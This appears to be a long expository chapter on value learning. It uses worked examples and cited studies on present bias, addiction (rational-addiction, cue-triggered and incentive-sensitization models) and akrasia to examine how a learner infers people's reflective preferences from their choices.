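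Hyperbolic discounting, which fits people better, multiplies a reward that is $d$ days away by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ sets the strength of the discounting. With $k = 1$, a person takes \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money counts as only \$55. Offered \$100 in 30 days or \$110 in 31, the same person prefers the \$110, which counts as \$3.44 against \$3.23 for the \$100, but switches to the \$100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

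Economists often use a simpler version in which a present-bias factor β, between 0 and 1, multiplies everything that is not immediate, and an ordinary discount factor δ applies to each further period. This β is unrelated to the rationality parameter, α. The example below leaves out δ because it is close to 1 over a day or two.

Suppose the office worker has β = 0.5 and is now walking to lunch, choosing between a doughnut shop and a vegetarian café. The doughnut gives 7 when eaten and −3 later, in sluggishness and regret. The café meal gives 2 when eaten and 5 later.

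| | On eating | Later | Value at the door | Value a day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | 7 | −3 | 7 − 1.5 = 5.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Café | 2 | 5 | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 |

With these payoffs, the worker at the door prefers the doughnut only if β is below 0.625. Without present bias, the café is better, by 7 to 4. The usual reason for treating the café as the reflective preference is that the worker prefers it at all times except for a few minutes at the door. During those minutes the worker judges the doughnut to be better, which distinguishes present bias from acting against one's own current judgement.

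### People who foresee the switch and people who don't

A *naive* person doesn't expect to change their mind, while a *sophisticated* person does and plans around it. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising on the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit on the step after that is 30. With hyperbolic discounting and $k = 1$, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so joining seems worthwhile. Once the person is at the gym, however, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better.

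The naive person buys the membership and never exercises, while the sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the *resolute* person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. All three have the same reward function and discounting. A learner that mistook the sophisticated person for a resolute one would infer that this person cared too little about fitness to pay the fee.

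### Choices at the door

Suppose first that the learner sees only what the worker does at the door, and that the worker chooses by softmax with α = 1. The doughnut's advantage there is 1, so the worker takes it on 73 per cent of visits. Under the noise-based treatment, the learner infers that the doughnut is worth 1 more than the café, when it is actually worth 3 less.

The agency-based treatment does no better, for the same reasons as in the lunch counter example. Over a hundred visits, plain counting gives the doughnut 19 bits of credit and the café almost none, while ADAM gives neither goal a meaningful score.

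For the explicit-bias treatment, let $n$ be the doughnut's advantage on eating (here 5) and $l$ its advantage later (here −8). The choices at the door reveal only that

$$n + \beta l = 1.$$

This equation fits a worker with β = 1 who simply likes doughnuts as well as it fits the real worker. The learner therefore stays undecided unless its prior favours one of the two, though being undecided is better than being confident in the wrong answer.

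Economists have run into the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, the estimation of preferences from sequences of decisions. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, 2025) prove that once the analyst fixes the utility of one option at zero, exactly one set of utilities fits the choices perfectly for each pair of values of β and δ. So the choices can't show that any particular β is wrong.

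Knowing β is not enough either. Suppose the learner knows that β = 0.5, but the doughnut gives 3 when eaten and 5 later. Its value at the door is still 5.5, so the worker behaves as before, but its full value is now 8, and an unbiased person would choose it over the café. Skalse and Abate prove a general version. In nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, for any true reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in the biased person but a different best policy for someone who discounts exponentially. The only exception is when the two people discount the first step equally. The result holds even with unlimited data. It shows that a misleading reward function exists, but it doesn't show that a learner will settle on it. In this case, a prior that makes later benefits from doughnuts unlikely would help.

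### Choices made in advance

Suppose the worker also orders lunch a day ahead on some days. On those days, the café's advantage is 1.5, and the worker orders the doughnut only 18 per cent of the time.

The noise-based treatment pools the two kinds of choice, so its answer depends on how many there are of each. With equal numbers, the worker takes the doughnut 46 per cent of the time and the learner infers a slight preference of 0.17 for the café. If nine choices in ten happen at the door, it infers a preference of 0.74 for the doughnut. If a lunch counter took more orders in advance, the learner would therefore infer different preferences even though the customers' preferences had not changed.

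The agency-based treatment counts the switch from café to doughnut as part of what the person values. With a hundred advance orders and a hundred visits, plain counting gives "eat at the café" about 3 bits. A utility function that values the café in advance and the doughnut at the door gets about 50, which far outweighs its slightly longer description. Weighting policies by simplicity makes the two roughly tie, as it did for the colleague who ate doughnuts on baking days.

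The agency measure ADAM doesn't give the worker credit for walking the long way round to avoid the doughnut shop. It compares the worker with every possible policy, including the short one of walking straight past the shop and into the café, which makes the detour wasted effort. The detour makes sense only for someone who might go into the shop, and the formula has no term for that risk.

The explicit-bias treatment gains the most. The advance orders add a second equation:

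$$\beta(n + l) = -1.5.$$

Since β is positive, $n + l$ must be negative, so the café is better overall. The two equations also rule out β = 1, because $n + l$ would then have to equal both 1 and −1.5. They don't determine β exactly, so the learner can't tell how much better the café is. The difference is 3 if β = 0.5 and about 1.9 if β = 0.8. But the learner no longer mistakes which option is better.

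This assumes that lunch is worth the same to the worker however they order it. Skalse and Abate's theorem still applies when the record includes advance orders, because it allows a reward at any step, including ordering. A learner that allowed for such rewards could infer that the worker enjoys the feeling of having ordered something healthy.

### The restaurant grid

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built this kind of learner for a small simulated town, a grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical branches of a doughnut chain, D1 and D2. Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another a step later. The simulated people choose by softmax, with expected utility

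$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

where $s$ is the person's location, $a$ the next move, and $d$ how far ahead the person is looking. $s'$ and $a'$ are the location and move after that. Naive and sophisticated people differ only in how they predict $a'$. A naive person expects to choose later with the discounts that apply now, at delay $d+1$. A sophisticated person knows that the delay will be zero by then, so that whatever is at hand will count in full.

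Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café along the shortest route, which passes D2, but when she reaches D2 she goes in and has a doughnut. This is a poor route whichever food she prefers, because D1 was closer to where she started. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids D2. If that route didn't exist, she would either go directly to D1 or, if she valued the café highly enough, walk past D2 knowing that she would resist.

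The learner infers the person's utilities, beliefs, discount strength $k$ and noise level α, as well as whether the person discounts and, if so, whether naively. It starts from uniform priors on all of these. Evans and colleagues found that it infers from Alice's route that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to walk past D2.

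The doughnut payoffs from the earlier example show how narrow this range is. With β = 0.5, Alice sets out for the café only if its total value exceeds 4. At the door of D2 the doughnut is worth 5.5 and the café is still some steps away, so she counts only half its value, and she stops if the total is below 11. Her route therefore places the café between 4 and 11. Beth's route also ties the two quantities together. If the café were worth very little to her she would have gone for a doughnut, and if it were worth a great deal compared with her discounting she could have walked past D2. (If the noodle shop is closed, her route has another explanation, that she was heading there without knowing.)

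The learner favoured the café for the person who chose doughnuts on two trips out of three because, on the other trip, this person took the same detour as Beth. It gave the café a probability of 0.59 ± 0.05. A learner that doesn't model time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise. The probability was only slightly above even, partly because the prior gives considerable weight to very noisy choosers. It rose when Evans and colleagues made high noise less likely.

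They then asked people to make the same inferences. In the first experiment, 120 subjects saw either Alice's or Beth's route, after two earlier trips that suggested she liked the café, and rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Subjects rated temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above wanting variety, liking doughnuts or liking long walks.

In the second experiment, 71 subjects saw one of the routes without the earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned mistaken beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The learner ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation explains the routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range. Temptation is therefore a good explanation of a single odd trip only when other behaviour shows what the person likes.

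In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw the three trips, and 54 per cent judged that the person preferred the café. The reported margin is 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It is still evidence against the idea that people infer preferences by counting choices, since most subjects would then have picked the doughnut. But agreement with human judges doesn't show that the learner is right about anyone's real preferences. Evans and colleagues assumed that people are good at this kind of inference in familiar settings, and listed finding a better standard as a priority.

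### How large the bias is

For a time, much of the evidence came from choices between sums of money on different dates. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had people schedule real work, and ran a companion study with money. They found very little time inconsistency over money and considerably more over work. One likely reason is that people don't consume money as soon as they receive it, as they might a doughnut.

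Later reviews also found that present bias varies with the type of reward. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates from 28 articles that used the same experimental method. On average people were present-biased, and the type of reward explained more of the variation than anything else, although less so after a correction for selective reporting. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, covered 86 studies and estimated β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. The bias was weaker for work than for real consumption such as food.

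People also seem to foresee some, but not all, of their bias. In an online experiment by Cerrone and co-authors (2026), participants took on 14 per cent fewer tasks when the work was due that day, and had predicted a drop of 10 per cent. Most people may therefore be somewhere between Alice and Beth.

The worker with β = 0.5 is thus an extreme case. At β = 0.75, the café is already better at the door, by 5.75 to 4.75. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, found that at least half of the subjects in his experiments were time-consistent. A learner that assumed β = 0.5 for everyone would also infer false values. Suppose a second worker has no present bias and enjoys doughnuts more, with an advantage of 5 on eating and a disadvantage of 4 later. At the door, this worker makes the same choice as the first. If the learner knows the 5 and assumes β = 0.5, it infers a later disadvantage of 8 and wrongly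 concludes that the second worker would prefer the café. An advance order would reveal the mistake, because the second worker would order doughnuts then too.

### A change of mind or new information

Advance choices have a weakness, though. In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack a week ahead, and about half chose a healthy one. When the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again on the day, about 20 per cent did. Present bias could explain the change, but Strack and Taubinsky (2021) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that people without it could produce the same figures.

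In their example, everyone has a 20 per cent chance of feeling overfull on the day, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1. Someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel should choose the healthy snack, because the expected advantage of the unhealthy one, 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5, is negative. If 38 per cent of people don't know in advance and the rest do, about half choose the healthy snack in advance and 20 per cent choose it on the day. Everyone who switches goes from healthy to unhealthy.

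Strack and Taubinsky prove that with two options, such data rule out time consistency only if people who preferred one option in advance *always* prefer the other on the day. They know of no such study with so complete a reversal. The office worker, who chooses the doughnut 18 per cent of the time in advance and 73 per cent at the door, doesn't meet the condition either. This matters because a value learner should respond in opposite ways to present bias and new information. If the worker is present-biased, the advance order is the better guide to what they want. If they have learned something since, such as how hungry they are, the choice at the door is the better guide, and holding them to the café would harm them.

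The same uncertainty affects estimates of β. Strack and Taubinsky consider someone who plans to do half of a task in the first of two periods but, when the time comes, does 45 per cent on average. Augenblick and colleagues observed roughly this pattern. Depending on what the person learned in between and how sharply the work becomes more unpleasant as they do more of it, β could be anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, where a value above 1 means a bias towards the future.

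Abbring and colleagues try to solve this problem by using circumstances that change later payoffs but not present ones. If the café started giving its customers a free dessert the next day, the worker's response at the door would show how much weight they give to tomorrow. Two such circumstances usually narrow β and δ down to a finite number of pairs, at least for sophisticated people. But they found that in practice such data give a good estimate of the product βδ but not of either factor separately, so a present-biased person looks much like one who is merely impatient. They suggest looking at whether people pay to restrict their own future choices, which someone whose tastes merely change has no reason to do. But Strack and Taubinsky show that adding data on who accepts such commitments doesn't solve the identification problem, and naive people wouldn't ask for a commitment anyway.

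Prices work better, because time inconsistency can be identified when people can put a price on their preferences, as Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show in the published version of their paper. Suppose the worker names a payment, due next month, for switching lunches. A day ahead, β reduces the value of lunch and payment equally and cancels out, so the worker asks for 3 to give up the café, the full difference in value between the two lunches. β itself can be measured with an unpleasant chore, also paid next month. Someone who asks for 10 when choosing in advance, and on average 20 on the day, has a β of 0.5. The method requires that people's expectations about what next month's money will be worth to them stay the same between the two choices. Applying a β measured on chores to doughnuts would also be risky, because the bias varies a lot with the type of reward.

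### Successive selves as one agent

Kosoy's agency-based theory has no present-bias factor, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests it might not need one. A person's successive selves could act as a single agent through superrationality, the idea that agents who reason alike should each pick the policy that is best if they all pick it. The worker at the shop door today would then be choosing for every later visit as well.

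The example partly supports this. With $m$ more lunches to come, always taking the doughnut is worth $5.5 + 2m$ to the worker at the door, and always going to the café is worth $4.5 + 3.5m$. One more lunch is enough to make the café better, by 8 to 7.5. So if the selves acted as a single agent, that agent would prefer the café, which agrees with the reflective preference, and nobody would need to specify β.

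But if the worker's selves cooperated, the worker wouldn't take the doughnut on 73 per cent of visits. The suggestion describes how the selves could avoid the error, while the learner has to interpret the behaviour of someone who makes it. Beth doesn't fit either, because she would walk straight past D2 if she could rely on her later self to cooperate. Instead she takes a detour, treating that self as an opponent. The argument also doesn't help with a single visit, such as one on the last day in a town, because the worker at the door then has no later lunches to gain by cooperating and prefers the doughnut by 5.5 to 4.5. Kosoy's policy is to start with the simplest model and extend it only once it is clearly inadequate, and a one-off lunch already seems to require the extension.

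## Addiction: skilled pursuit of what a person wants to give up

The office worker at the café door changes their mind as lunch gets closer, and a value learner can look for that change. Evans and colleagues mention the harder case of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets smoking. This person buys the next packet before the last one runs out and leaves a warm party to smoke in the rain. Each cigarette also strengthens the desire for later ones, so the behaviour partly creates the preference that a learner would infer from it.

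Many smokers try to quit and fail. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) reports that in the United States in 2000, 70 per cent of smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day to try to quit, but only 4.7 per cent stayed off cigarettes for more than three months.

The noise-based treatment probably gives the wrong answer for these people. In the early 1990s the average American smoker tried to quit about once every eight and a half months. If each attempt lasts three days, the smoker goes without cigarettes on about four days a year and smokes on the other 361. With a rationality parameter α of 1, the learner infers that a day with cigarettes is worth 4.5 more than a day without, over six times the inferred liking for doughnuts in the lunch counter example. The learner treats the four days of abstinence as random slips,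 although the smoker was trying hardest on those days.

### Rational addiction

Some economists would accept the learner's conclusion. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that people foresee the consequences and follow a consistent plan. In their model, utility at any moment depends on current smoking $c$, on other consumption, and on a stock $S$ of past smoking. The simplest version of the stock changes according to

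$$\dot S = c - \lambda S,$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which the effects of past smoking wear off. A larger stock makes a smoker worse off overall, through poor health for example, but also makes the next cigarette more valuable to them. The smoker takes both effects into account and chooses the lifetime path of smoking with the highest discounted utility.

Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for a person if consuming more now leads that person to consume more later. Near a steady level of consumption, this happens when

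$$(\sigma + 2\lambda)\,u_{cS} > -u_{SS}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, $u_{cS}$ is how much a larger stock adds to the value of one more cigarette, and $-u_{SS}$ is how quickly the harm from adding to the stock increases as the stock grows. The last two terms include any effect on earnings. Impatient people meet the condition more easily because they give less weight to the later harm.

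If the addiction is strong enough, smoking keeps rising when the stock is above a threshold and falls to zero when it is below. A stressful year can push someone over the threshold, and they may keep smoking after the stress ends. The model also implies that people end strong addictions abruptly, because cutting down slowly maintains the stock that makes cigarettes attractive. The model produces cycles of bingeing and dieting when it includes two stocks that wear off at different rates, such as body weight and a habit of eating.

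Becker and Murphy's most distinctive prediction is that smokers who expect cigarettes to cost more next year will smoke less now, to avoid carrying an expensive habit into that year. They also cite evidence that smokers respond to distant harms. Cigarette consumption per person fell by 34 per cent in the 11 years after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking, in 1964.

In "A Theory of Rational Addiction", Becker and Murphy doubt smokers who say they want to quit but can't. They compare them to single people who say they want to marry but are unable to. In both cases, they argue, the person will act once the long-term benefits exceed the short-term drawbacks by enough. They see failed attempts to quit as a reasonable way to search for an easier method. They accept that many addicts are unhappy, often because of the events that led to the addiction, but think they would be even unhappier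 without the drug. A value learner built on this model would help a smoker obtain cigarettes.

### The same smoking with present bias

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, tested the prediction about prices by looking at the months between a state's decision to raise cigarette taxes and when the increase took effect. American birth certificates record how much the mother smokes, which gave them about four million observations a year. Mothers smoked less once the state announced the increase, before the price changed, so at least this group of smokers does look ahead.

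But looking ahead doesn't imply sticking to a plan. Gruber and Köszegi added a present-bias factor β to Becker and Murphy's model and found that the modified model also predicts less smoking before a price rise. Their data could not distinguish the two versions. *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency* (Piccoli and Tiezzi, 2020) presents a test that separates time-consistent smokers from naive ones, but it gives only an upper bound on β.

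The two versions imply opposite things about what the smoker wants. Suppose Carol and Dan both smoke, and quitting would cause each of them 6 units of discomfort from withdrawal and irritability. Carol has no present bias and would get 5 units of benefit from quitting. Dan is present-biased, with a β of 0.5, and would get 10.

| | Quitting today | Quitting next month, as judged today |
|---|---|---|
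| Carol | 5 − 6 = −1 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Dan | 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 | 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 |

Carol and Dan both keep smoking, and a learner that sees only this can't tell them apart. But Carol is better off smoking, while Dan loses 4 by always putting off quitting. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that the harm smokers do to themselves is worth about $30 a packet. In Becker and Murphy's model, smokers have already taken this harm into account, so it gives no reason for a tax. Gruber and Köszegi find that if smokers have even modest present bias, the best tax is at least a dollar a packet higher than it would be without that bias.

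Some smokers misjudge their future behaviour. Of American high school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent of that group had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a packet a day, 74 per cent of those who expected to stop were smoking five years later, compared with 72 per cent of those who expected to continue. A learner trained only to predict behaviour would therefore ignore what these heavy smokers said about quitting, although it may have been a sincere report of what they wanted.

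### Wanting and liking

Both economic models assume that people take drugs because they value the experience, at least at that moment. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge dispute this. They separate liking, the pleasure of consuming something, from "wanting", an urge to consume it that cues can trigger and that may be unconscious. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system more reactive in vulnerable people, sometimes for years, which intensifies "wanting" but not liking.

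*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can measure liking without relying on choice. When Berridge and colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas, the rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they still licked their lips normally when an experimenter put sugar solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more, but they showed no more signs of enjoying it.

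A later experiment separated the two completely. Researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a brain region that can activate the same motivational circuits, whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Other evidence indicated that they still found the shocks unpleasant, yet a noise-based learner would infer that they valued being shocked.

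In one human study, experienced cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for a salt solution. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Up to 45 per cent of Parkinson's patients on certain drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating.

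How far this extends beyond addiction is less clear. The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) treats the separation as unusual, arising mostly when something interferes with the dopamine system. If that is right, what people choose for lunch is reasonable evidence of what they enjoy, but taking cocaine is poor evidence that they enjoy it. Robinson and Berridge don't apply their theory to every drug user. They note that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that many others use drugs for pleasure or company and can stop.

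Measuring how much people like something would also not be enough to tell a learner what they want on reflection. The drinkers in the ten-year study enjoyed alcohol as much as ever, so a learner that used pleasure ratings instead of choices would keep serving them drinks, even though some of them may have wanted to stop for the sake of their families.

### Cues that switch off preference

Bernheim and Rangel's *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004) turned this research into an economic model. In the model, a person is either in a cold mode, where they choose what they most prefer, or in a hot mode, where they always use the drug regardless of their preferences. The chance of entering the hot mode rises with past use and with exposure to cues, such as a bar where the person used to smoke. People know this, and in the cold mode they may avoid the bar or enter rehabilitation.

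This gives the explicit-bias treatment something definite to model. Suppose a former heavy smoker has a cigarette on 70 per cent of evenings at the pub and on 5 per cent of evenings at home. If the hot mode never occurs at home, and the smoker's preferences are the same in both places, the learner can solve

$$0.70 = h + (1-h)\times 0.05$$

to find that the probability $h$ of the hot mode at the pub is 68 per cent. The evenings at home then give the preference. With α = 1, not smoking is worth 2.9 more than smoking. A noise-based learner that saw this person mostly at the pub, on nine evenings out of ten, would infer that smoking was worth 0.55 more.

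The weak point is the assumption that the person's preferences are the same in both places. Many people think a cigarette goes well with beer, and someone who smokes only for that reason could produce exactly these figures. The learner needs to know how the person treats the pub. The hot mode is the better explanation if they start meeting friends elsewhere and say it is because of the cigarettes, but probably not if they look forward to the pub partly because they can smoke there.

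A learner's choice between the cue-triggered model and present bias also affects what kind of help it gives. Under present bias, a higher price makes smoking less attractive to Dan when he decides, so it may get him to quit. Under the cue-triggered model, a higher price can't influence someone in the hot mode, who will buy the drug anyway and have less money left for food and rent. Bernheim and Rangel therefore find that taxes on addictive substances can be counterproductive, even when people consume too much. They put more weight on removing cues, for instance by restricting advertising.

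In their model, people in the cold mode sometimes decide to use a drug because they prefer to, and that decision counts as rational, so not all addictive use is a mistake.

### Competence at getting the drug

An agency-based learner has more trouble with addiction than with an ordinary slip. When someone forgets their packed salad, the learner can put the clumsy behaviour down to limited competence. But an addicted person may be highly competent. Someone who depends on heroin has to raise money, find a dealer, judge whether the dealer is honest and avoid the police, then do it all again the next day under different conditions. Robinson and Berridge use this flexibility to argue against theories that explain addiction as a habit. For the same reason, a value learner can't dismiss the behaviour as a reflex.

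The agency measure ADAM gives higher scores to goals that are short to state and hard to achieve, such as "have heroin every day". If stating that goal takes 30 bits, and the shortest program that would obtain heroin as reliably as the person does takes 5,000, the score is 4,970. "Live without heroin" scores about zero, because a simple program that never bought heroin would do better than the person does.

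The score also depends on how hard the drug is to get. If a clinic began supplying the same person with free heroin, a very short program could collect it, and nearly all of the 4,970 bits would disappear. The person's desire for heroin and their wish to be free of it might be as strong as before. A smoker who lives near a shop that sells cigarettes would score near zero for the same reason. The measure therefore makes people look most committed to the drugs that are hardest to get, which are often illegal.

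The learner gives a person almost no credit for quitting, even when they succeed. Someone who has been sober for ten years may have changed jobs, dropped old friends and attended hundreds of meetings to stay that way. But, as with the office worker's detour round the doughnut shop, a program without cravings could do just as well by never drinking. The learner would need a model of the craving to recognise resistance as an achievement, and a learner with that model would already be using the explicit-bias treatment.

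### What quit attempts and commitments add

A quit attempt is some evidence that a smoker doesn't want to smoke, but Becker and Murphy can explain it as an experiment to find out how hard quitting is. Gruber and Köszegi reply that smokers would have to learn implausibly slowly to fail so often. More than half of serious attempts end within a week, and most smokers who try have tried several times. Repeated attempts are therefore stronger evidence than a single attempt, though they could still come from a smoker who hopes that quitting will be easy this time.

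Gruber and Köszegi draw a more useful distinction between quitting aids and self-control devices. A quitting aid, such as nicotine gum, makes not smoking less unpleasant, so Carol might try it. A self-control device makes smoking worse. In one study, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above a daily limit. Similarly, some people with alcohol problems take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink. Carol has no use for a self-control device, because it can only make her options worse.

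A deposit works in the same way. Suppose Carol and Dan could each put down a stake worth 3 and get it back only if they quit smoking next month and didn't start again. Carol would either lose the stake or give up something she values more than the benefits of quitting, so she declines. When the day came, the prospect of getting the stake back would raise the value of quitting for Dan from −1 to 0.5, so he would quit. Paying 3 now and getting it back later costs him 1.5 as he sees it today, less than the 2 he gains from quitting next month. If he foresees that he won't quit otherwise, he makes the deposit. If he is naive, he expects to quit anyway and sees no need for one.

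In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested such a contract in the Philippines. They offered randomly chosen smokers a savings account in which to deposit money for six months. At the end, the smokers took a urine test for nicotine and its by-product cotinine. They got their money back if they passed and forfeited it to charity if they failed. Another group received cards with unpleasant images or messages about smoking instead of the account offer.

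Eleven per cent of the smokers who were offered an account opened one. Those offered an account were 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at 12 months, half a year after the deposits had ended. If the offer affected only the people who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points. Some of that effect may have come from reminders or social pressure rather than the money at stake, because a bank employee visited account holders every week to collect deposits, according to an outline of the study, *Giné, Karlan, and Zinman (2010) on Committing to Quit Smoking* (2015). Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts, and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

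For a value learner, the decision to sign is more informative than continued abstinence at 12 months. Becker and Murphy's model can also explain lasting abstinence, because six months without cigarettes may bring the stock of past smoking below the threshold. The model less easily explains why someone would volunteer to lose their own money if they smoke.

Some of the 89 per cent who declined an account may still have wanted to quit. As an invented example, suppose half of the smokers want to quit and half do not, and that 20 per cent of the first half and 2 per cent of the second open an account. Take-up is then 11 per cent, as in the trial. The probability that a smoker wants to quit rises from 50 to 91 per cent if they open an account, but falls only to 45 per cent if they decline. A learner should therefore raise its estimate of this probability a great deal when a smoker opens an account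 and lower it only slightly when one declines.

Other research supports caution about interpreting refusals of commitment. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* cites findings that people seem to understand less than a quarter of their self-control problems, and that time inconsistency explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in demand for commitment. It adds that people who do understand their problems may avoid commitments because these are costly and the future is uncertain. Requests for commitment can also be misleading, as Suchy and Toussaert (2024) note in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, citing recent evidence that some people ask for a commitment by mistake. They propose to test how stable such requests are by eliciting the same people's preferences twice, with three different methods.

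So a single signature is weaker evidence than it looks. The case for discounting the smoking is strong when someone chooses a costly restriction with no cue to smoke present, chooses it again later, and is glad of it afterwards. The noise-based learner would still make little use of this evidence, because a few signatures count for almost nothing against thousands of cigarettes. The explicit-bias learner can give the signatures much more weight, because its model allows for people wanting to restrict their own choices.

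Researchers can use taxes to study smokers who never sign anything. If Becker and Murphy are right, a higher cigarette tax should make smokers worse off, but if many smokers resemble Dan, it could make them better off by helping them quit. In *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan (2005) matched tax rates to surveys of self-reported happiness in the United States and Canada. They used people's characteristics to predict who was likely to smoke. In both countries, higher taxes made likely smokers happier relative to people who were unlikely to smoke.

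This is hard to reconcile with the claim that smokers have already chosen what is best for them. But the evidence is about averages, and self-reported happiness is only a rough guide to what people would want on reflection. Some smokers may have gained by quitting while others kept smoking and paid more. A learner should therefore give more weight to the possibility that a given smoker wants to quit, but the result can't show which smokers do.

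### Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts

In his classic account, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes two addicts who take the same drug because of equally strong cravings but want different things. The unwilling addict hates the addiction and struggles against it, but fails to resist the craving. This person wants the drug and also wants not to act on that desire. The willing addict is glad to have the desire and would try to renew it if it began to fade.

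An unwilling addict and a willing one could behave identically on an ordinary day. Both plan ahead and react to cues, and because both are addicted, both would take the drug even if they preferred not to. A learner that infers values from drug use would be wrong about the unwilling addict but right about the willing one, who wants the drug on reflection. A learner that discounted all addictive use would make the opposite error, wrongly inferring that the willing addict wants to abstain.

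Willing addicts can be ordinary people. Bernheim and Rangel list caffeine as an addictive substance, and many coffee drinkers know they would get a headache without it, walk some distance for a good cup, and have no wish to stop. In the 2000 figures, 30 per cent of American smokers did not say they wanted to quit completely. Some of them may have been discouraged by past failures, but presumably others liked smoking enough to accept the risks.

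Frankfurt also describes a third addict, the "wanton," who has cravings but no view about whether to have them or act on them. If asked to think about it, this person might form a view that the learner could use. If no view forms, there may be no reflective preference for any of the three treatments to recover.

Frankfurt's description suggests looking at what people do when the craving is weak. An unwilling addict who has been clean for a month would try to stay that way, while a willing one would look for a way back to the drug. However, Bernheim and Rangel report that some experienced users enter detox with no intention of staying sober, because a period without the drug makes the next high more intense. A learner that stopped observing them once they were admitted would wrongly conclude that they wanted to quit.

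## Akrasia: acting against one's own current judgement

Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes a drug while wanting not to act on the craving. People with no addiction also do things they think they shouldn't. The philosopher Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think that drinking is best, Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Akrasia is the philosophical term for freely and intentionally doing one thing while judging that another would be better.

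Akrasia differs from present bias because the person's judgement doesn't change at the moment of acting. The office worker at the door judges the doughnut to be better when taking it, whereas Sam would still put abstaining first if the friend asked again halfway through the next glass.

### Davidson's puzzle and Holton's reply

Socrates denied that anyone could act this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) recounts, Donald Davidson explained in 1970 why the denial is tempting. He set out two plausible principles:

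- If a person wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes they are free to do either, they will do *a* if they intentionally do either.
- If a person judges that *a* would be better than *b*, they want to do *a* more than *b*.

Together these seem to rule out akrasia, yet Davidson was certain that it happens. He argued that akratic people judge that abstaining is better in the light of everything they have considered, but don't conclude outright that it is better, much as a detective can think that the evidence points to a suspect without yet deciding that the suspect is guilty. Davidson thought this was irrational but not contradictory.

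Sam is a counterexample, because he seems to have reached the outright conclusion and drinks anyway. Alfred Mele rejects the second principle instead. In his view, how strongly a person wants something can differ from how good they think it is, for instance because it is close at hand. This view is more useful for value learning, because a learner can estimate separately how good Sam thinks the wine is and how strongly he wants it.

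Richard Holton replied that weakness of will is different from akrasia. In the book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, he defines it as unreasonably revising a resolution, which is an intention formed to withstand an expected inclination. Suppose a runner resolves on Monday to run on Tuesday however tired they feel, then stays at home because they feel tired. By Holton's definition, this is weakness of will even if the runner now thinks that resting is better. Staying at home because of a broken leg would not be weakness of will, since revising the resolution would then be reasonable. Holton also claimed that his definition matches what people ordinarily mean by the term, but conceded in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, written with Joshua May, that he had overstated this.

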